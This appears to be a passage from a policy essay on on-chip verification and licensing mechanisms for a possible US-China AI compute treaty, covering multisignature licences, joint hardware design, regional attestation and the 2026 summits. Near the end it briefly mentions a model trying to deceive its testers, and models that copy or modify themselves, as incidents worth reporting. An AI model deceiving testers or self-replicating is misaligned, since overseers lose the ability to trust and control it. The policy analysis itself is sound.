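Nvidia's preferred alternative is optional software that the customer controls. This suits an honest data centre operator that wants to prove where its chips are. A government that intended to break a treaty would not install it, although the other side could learn something from the refusal. When Nvidia later offered customers monitoring software, it again insisted that there was no kill switch and that the software could only send data. But the data went to Nvidia, so a Chinese ministry would not find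 this very reassuring.

### What a rival has to fear

A chip that obeys one government's rules today may contain functions that its owner has not found, or may acquire them through a firmware update. The owner also has to consider whom a shut-off could target. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that bind every device alike from mechanisms that let an authority restrict particular users. An operating licence for an individual chip gives its issuer this power. They suggest that a lock that stops any chip too far from an approved landmark is less open to abuse, because whoever runs the landmarks can choose locations but cannot discriminate between devices. This would do little to reassure China, since most of its chips are in one country and whoever runs the landmarks could shut them all off by location.

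Verification can also reveal more than whether a state is complying. If a foreign landmark received hourly replies from each of 100,000 chips, its operators would learn roughly where the data centre was, how many chips it was running, and when it was down for repairs. This would help anyone planning sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to consider. A state could therefore refuse inspection even if it was complying. For a military data centre, Aarne and Petrie imagine an isolated network that releases only short, signed statements of compliance. That would protect the work, but the other side would still have to know that the data centre existed.

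### Designs that rivals could examine

The obvious remedy is to publish the design and let everyone look for flaws. Aarne and Petrie think governments could adapt existing open-source security projects, such as OpenTitan, a security chip design, and seL4, a small operating-system core, for the software and logic of a verification device. They propose that the designers justify each choice to international reviewers, so that any choice without a good technical reason would stand out. Suspicious states may still insist on designing the device together from the beginning. The case for joint design is strongest for the protective enclosure, because physical tamper protection is a less mature science than cryptography and experts cannot verify it mathematically to the same extent.

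If the rivals cannot work together, each could supply its own processor. Everything the device did would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese one had it too. Aarne and Petrie would put both processors inside two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc. They accept that duplication might raise the overhead from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent, and hope this would be tolerable. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it trusted the blocs not to collude.

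This arrangement is better at preventing a bloc from secretly granting permission than from secretly sabotaging chips. If a mismatch locks the device, either bloc could lock the other's chips by building a processor that gives a wrong answer on command. Joint testing would make such sabotage harder to hide but could not rule it out.

Under a simpler scheme, each side would fit verification devices to its own chips. Neither could then use the devices to sabotage the other, but neither would have reason to trust the other's devices, since the chips' owner is also the party most likely to cheat. Aarne and Petrie propose swapping only the enclosures. China would make the boxes that protect American chips, and the United States would make the boxes for Chinese chips. Each would have good reason to make a box that the other could not open undetected. They would not swap the processors inside, because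 a rival could plant a flaw in them that restricted the owner's chips. This division makes sense, but both sides would still need to examine the processors' design.

### Two signatures out of three

Shared keys are meant to stop any one government from using a licence system against other states. Suppose the United States, China, and a group of other states that signs as one each hold a key. Every chip under the treaty needs a new operating licence each month, and at least two of the three key holders must sign it.

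Suppose Washington refuses to sign for a Chinese data centre with 100,000 chips. If China and the group both sign, the chips keep running. If Washington persuades the group to refuse as well, China has only its own signature, and the chips stop when their current licences run out. China and the group could stop a data centre in Tennessee in the same way, by both refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Who can keep a Chinese data centre running | Who can stop it |
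|---|---|---|
| One | China alone | Nobody without China's help |
| Two | China with one other party | The United States and the group together |
| Three | Only all three together | Any one party |

The licences that keep AI chips running could be signed by the United States, China and a group of other countries. If a licence needed only one signature, a party that broke the treaty could keep renewing its own. If it needed all three, the United States and China could each shut down the other's chips at will. Requiring two signatures avoids both problems only if the group judges violations fairly. China would be outvoted in important disputes if the group were made up of American allies, and the United States would worry if the group depended on Chinese trade.

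The United States and China might therefore ask for a fourth keyholder, so that each had a reliable ally. If two signatures were still enough, each country and its ally could renew that country's licences. Both countries would feel safe, but nobody could block either one's renewals. A shut-off that both of the strongest parties can accept is likely to work mainly against everybody else.

Changing the rules is separate from renewing licences. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, all the major parties must sign any new set of rules. Each set expires after perhaps three months, but a majority can extend it if the parties cannot agree on a new one. The most risk-tolerant party can therefore veto tighter limits.

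A party that uses its veto can still be pressured to give way. Suppose algorithms improve, and the United States and the group want to lower the limit on training from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, but China refuses. The other two can threaten not to extend the existing rules, in which case every chip under the treaty locks at the end of the three months. This would hurt them too, since their own chips would lock. But a party that had secretly found a way around its own devices could carry out the threat and keep using its chips while its rivals' chips were locked.

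Letting any one party extend the old rules would remove the threat. But it would also let a government publicly accept a stricter limit, then secretly sign an extension of the looser one for its own data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking each signing key inside a secure device that numbers its signatures, so that no party can approve two conflicting versions. How to build such a device is still a research question. They would also like expired chips to fall back to a basic mode that allows small computations, which would make a deadlock much less frightening, but they doubt early devices could do this.

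### Checks outside the chip, and regional authorities

The network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues describe avoid much of this bargaining. A sensor that only takes measurements cannot turn anything off, and it works with Huawei chips as well as Nvidia ones. Each government could build its own sensors, let the other take a few apart, and install the rest in the other's data centres. The host would still worry about what the sensors picked up, so it would want the readings to go through a computer that both sides trusted and that revealed only whether the host had complied. The two sides would then face the problem of joint design again, though for far fewer machines.

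Governments could also begin with much less than full verification. If trusted devices are scarce, Aarne and Petrie suggest using them only to run agreed safety tests on a finished model. The other side would learn that this model had passed, but not how its makers had trained it or whether they had another model that would fail.

Most countries have few AI chips to inspect, and they have their own reasons to distrust a system that Washington and Beijing run together. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees models with published weights as one of the main routes to independence for countries without enough chips to train their own. He would keep those models widely available and put the safeguards in the hardware, with chips attesting to their work under a multilateral institution comparable to the International Atomic Energy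 Agency.

Regional authorities could do some of this checking. A South American authority, for example, could collect signed statements from chips in Brazil and its neighbours and tell outsiders only whether the chips had complied. Brazil would not have to send details of its data centres to Washington, and no American official would hold the keys. This seems a good way to address the dependence that Vipra and others fear.

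Regional attestation would do less for the two main rivals, the United States and China. China would be the largest member of an Asian authority, so Washington would hardly trust that authority's statements about Chinese data centres. Regional attestation would also need the same openly examined chips or devices as a global treaty, because a manufacturer that had kept copies of its chips' keys could forge statements in any region.

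### What a treaty would have to settle

Aarne and Petrie name three general conditions for using FlexHEG devices in an international agreement: the parties trust the design, they can stop others from undermining or circumventing it, and the relevant chips have it. They expect an international body to set the standard, keep the registries and oversee production. Factories could admit inspectors and also use machines that need a code from the international body before making any other design. Customers would receive devices at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy a sabotaged batch.

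Older chips would be harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie propose a census, after which they hope owners could send some existing chips back to be fitted with the new devices. The rest would have to be registered and inspected, with limits on how many could work together. Aarne and Petrie admit that a government could pressure companies to falsify their records.

Export enforcement complicates a treaty because, if the estimates of smuggling are right, an honest Chinese census would have to list hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips. The owners would be giving American prosecutors a record of who had bought them, and Beijing would be admitting to a trade that Washington is trying to stop. For export enforcement to grow into a treaty, the United States would probably have to offer an amnesty for chips already in China, which would be unpopular in Congress.

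The parties would also have to keep renegotiating which chips and clusters the treaty covered. They might tighten the limits if small clusters became more dangerous than expected, or loosen them if inspections worked well. The devices could not force a country with its own chip factories to keep installing them, so every revision would need that country's consent. Aarne and Petrie think it would be enough to govern the frontier as it moves, because whoever has the most compute will stay ahead and can use its better models for defence. This argument is more reassuring to the United States, which has the most compute, than to China.

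Rival states are likely to disagree about what the treaty is for. A state that is behind in AI will want a guarantee that the balance of power will not change much, for instance through equal caps on training, shared access to the best models or a veto over new runs. A state that is ahead will prefer to promise only that it won't use its AI to threaten the other's security, above all its nuclear deterrent. Aarne and Petrie explain that the leader would give up a lot under the first kind of guarantee, while the second is difficult to verify because a new technology might undermine deterrence in unforeseen ways. Better chips would not settle this disagreement, though they could make some of the promises easier to check.

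Aarne and Petrie judge that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves, so long as the checks worked. Under verification, a party that catches the other cheating can respond at once. If the chips enforce the rules, a party that secretly breaks the mechanism gains a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips remain restricted. Verification alone would also be easier to accept for states that fear a foreign off-switch. Its drawback is that if the agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately use all their chips for the work it had prohibited.

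### Chinese-made chips

A feature in Nvidia's chips has no effect on a data centre full of Huawei's. Huawei's output is small, but a treaty would have to account for it. The lowest estimate David Feith gives for that output in 2026 is equivalent to 62,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. A B300 is more than twice as fast as the chips in the 29-day run described earlier, so one year's production would be enough for that run if the software could use Huawei's chips as efficiently.

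Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. This makes American chips valuable to Chinese companies for now and gives Beijing a reason to discuss terms for getting them. But a treaty might take years to negotiate, and the fewer American chips China uses, the less a mechanism inside those chips can verify. Aarne and Petrie note that no country can yet make frontier chips entirely on its own. They suggest that countries could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no bloc could leave an agreement and quickly make unmonitored chips. China is instead trying to build its own supply chain, and American export controls give it a good reason to continue.

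The United States would also have to trust Chinese hardware. It has barred new Huawei equipment from American telecoms networks for fear of espionage, much the same fear that Chinese officials voiced about the H20. If Huawei built a counter into its chips to record training operations, American officials would not believe the count without examining the design, and Huawei might be no more willing than Nvidia to reveal it.

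### The talks of 2026

The two governments have at least been talking. After Trump visited Beijing in May, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found uncertain promise in the new channels for dialogue, while an analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

Xi Jinping returned the visit in September. He urged safeguards on AI and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), states that the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange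 is due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The United States and China did not define an incident when they agreed to set up an incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". An international body that inspected American chip factories would presumably count as such a scheme.

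The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on rented chips took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on guardrails but gives no details.

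Bessent reported the most specific result in a television interview the next day, saying that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Chinese account does not mention this, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Chip features could do little to verify such an agreement soon. Aarne and Petrie regard checks on the chips inside drones as speculative, partly because an army could replace a restricted chip with an unrestricted one when war broke out.

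Neither the American passage on AI from September nor the Chinese account from November mentions verification or limits on training. The talks have so far produced a dialogue, a channel and a spoken promise, none of which requires an on-chip mechanism.

The incident channel could still create a use for such a mechanism. If an American laboratory found that a model had tried to deceive its testers, and the US government warned China, Chinese officials might suspect a trick to slow them down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that data centres could prove such an incident had happened if they kept verifiable records. This would be a much smaller request than a treaty, and both sides would have an interest in believing a true warning.

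Experts also share more common ground than the summits suggest. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. A Chinese standards body told AI providers to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Prominent Chinese and Western scientists jointly called for red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, and wanted governments to preserve the ability to do this. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection cannot show how common the view is, but it makes it hard to argue that China would reject every shut-off on principle. China's government also supports discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, while the US government currently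 rejects international oversight more plainly than China does.

### Enforcement first

The talks continued despite a new export restriction in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. But a treaty with inspections would require far more trust than a dialogue, and the H20 dispute suggests such trust would be hard to build. Chinese officials objected to a tracking function that nobody had shown to exist, and they would have better grounds to object to one that American officials had already used against Chinese buyers.

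Pressure may give China a reason to bargain, depending on what Washington has to offer. The small number of H200 orders suggests that Beijing will not concede much for second-tier chips, though Moonshot's reliance on overseas computing power suggests that access to the best chips abroad may be worth something. A location check makes that access harder to get illegally, but it adds little leverage until Washington states its terms.

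If Washington enforces first, China will probably be less willing to accept mechanisms inside American chips, but the effect on its willingness to accept other kinds of checks is less certain. Washington could limit the damage by publishing the design of its location check, prohibiting a shut-off by law and requiring American data centres to respond to the same signals.

The United States could also offer a trial in a third country. Chinese companies would rent advanced chips in Malaysia, and both governments would attach their own sensors to check whether the chips were doing the work the companies had declared. Neither government would have to open a data centre at home to the other's sensors, and each would learn whether it could trust them. The November rule makes such a trial harder to arrange, because the data centre would now need an American licence for the chips. BIS could grant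 one on condition that the sensors were installed. This would be the first time BIS had offered China computing power in return for a check on how Chinese companies used it.
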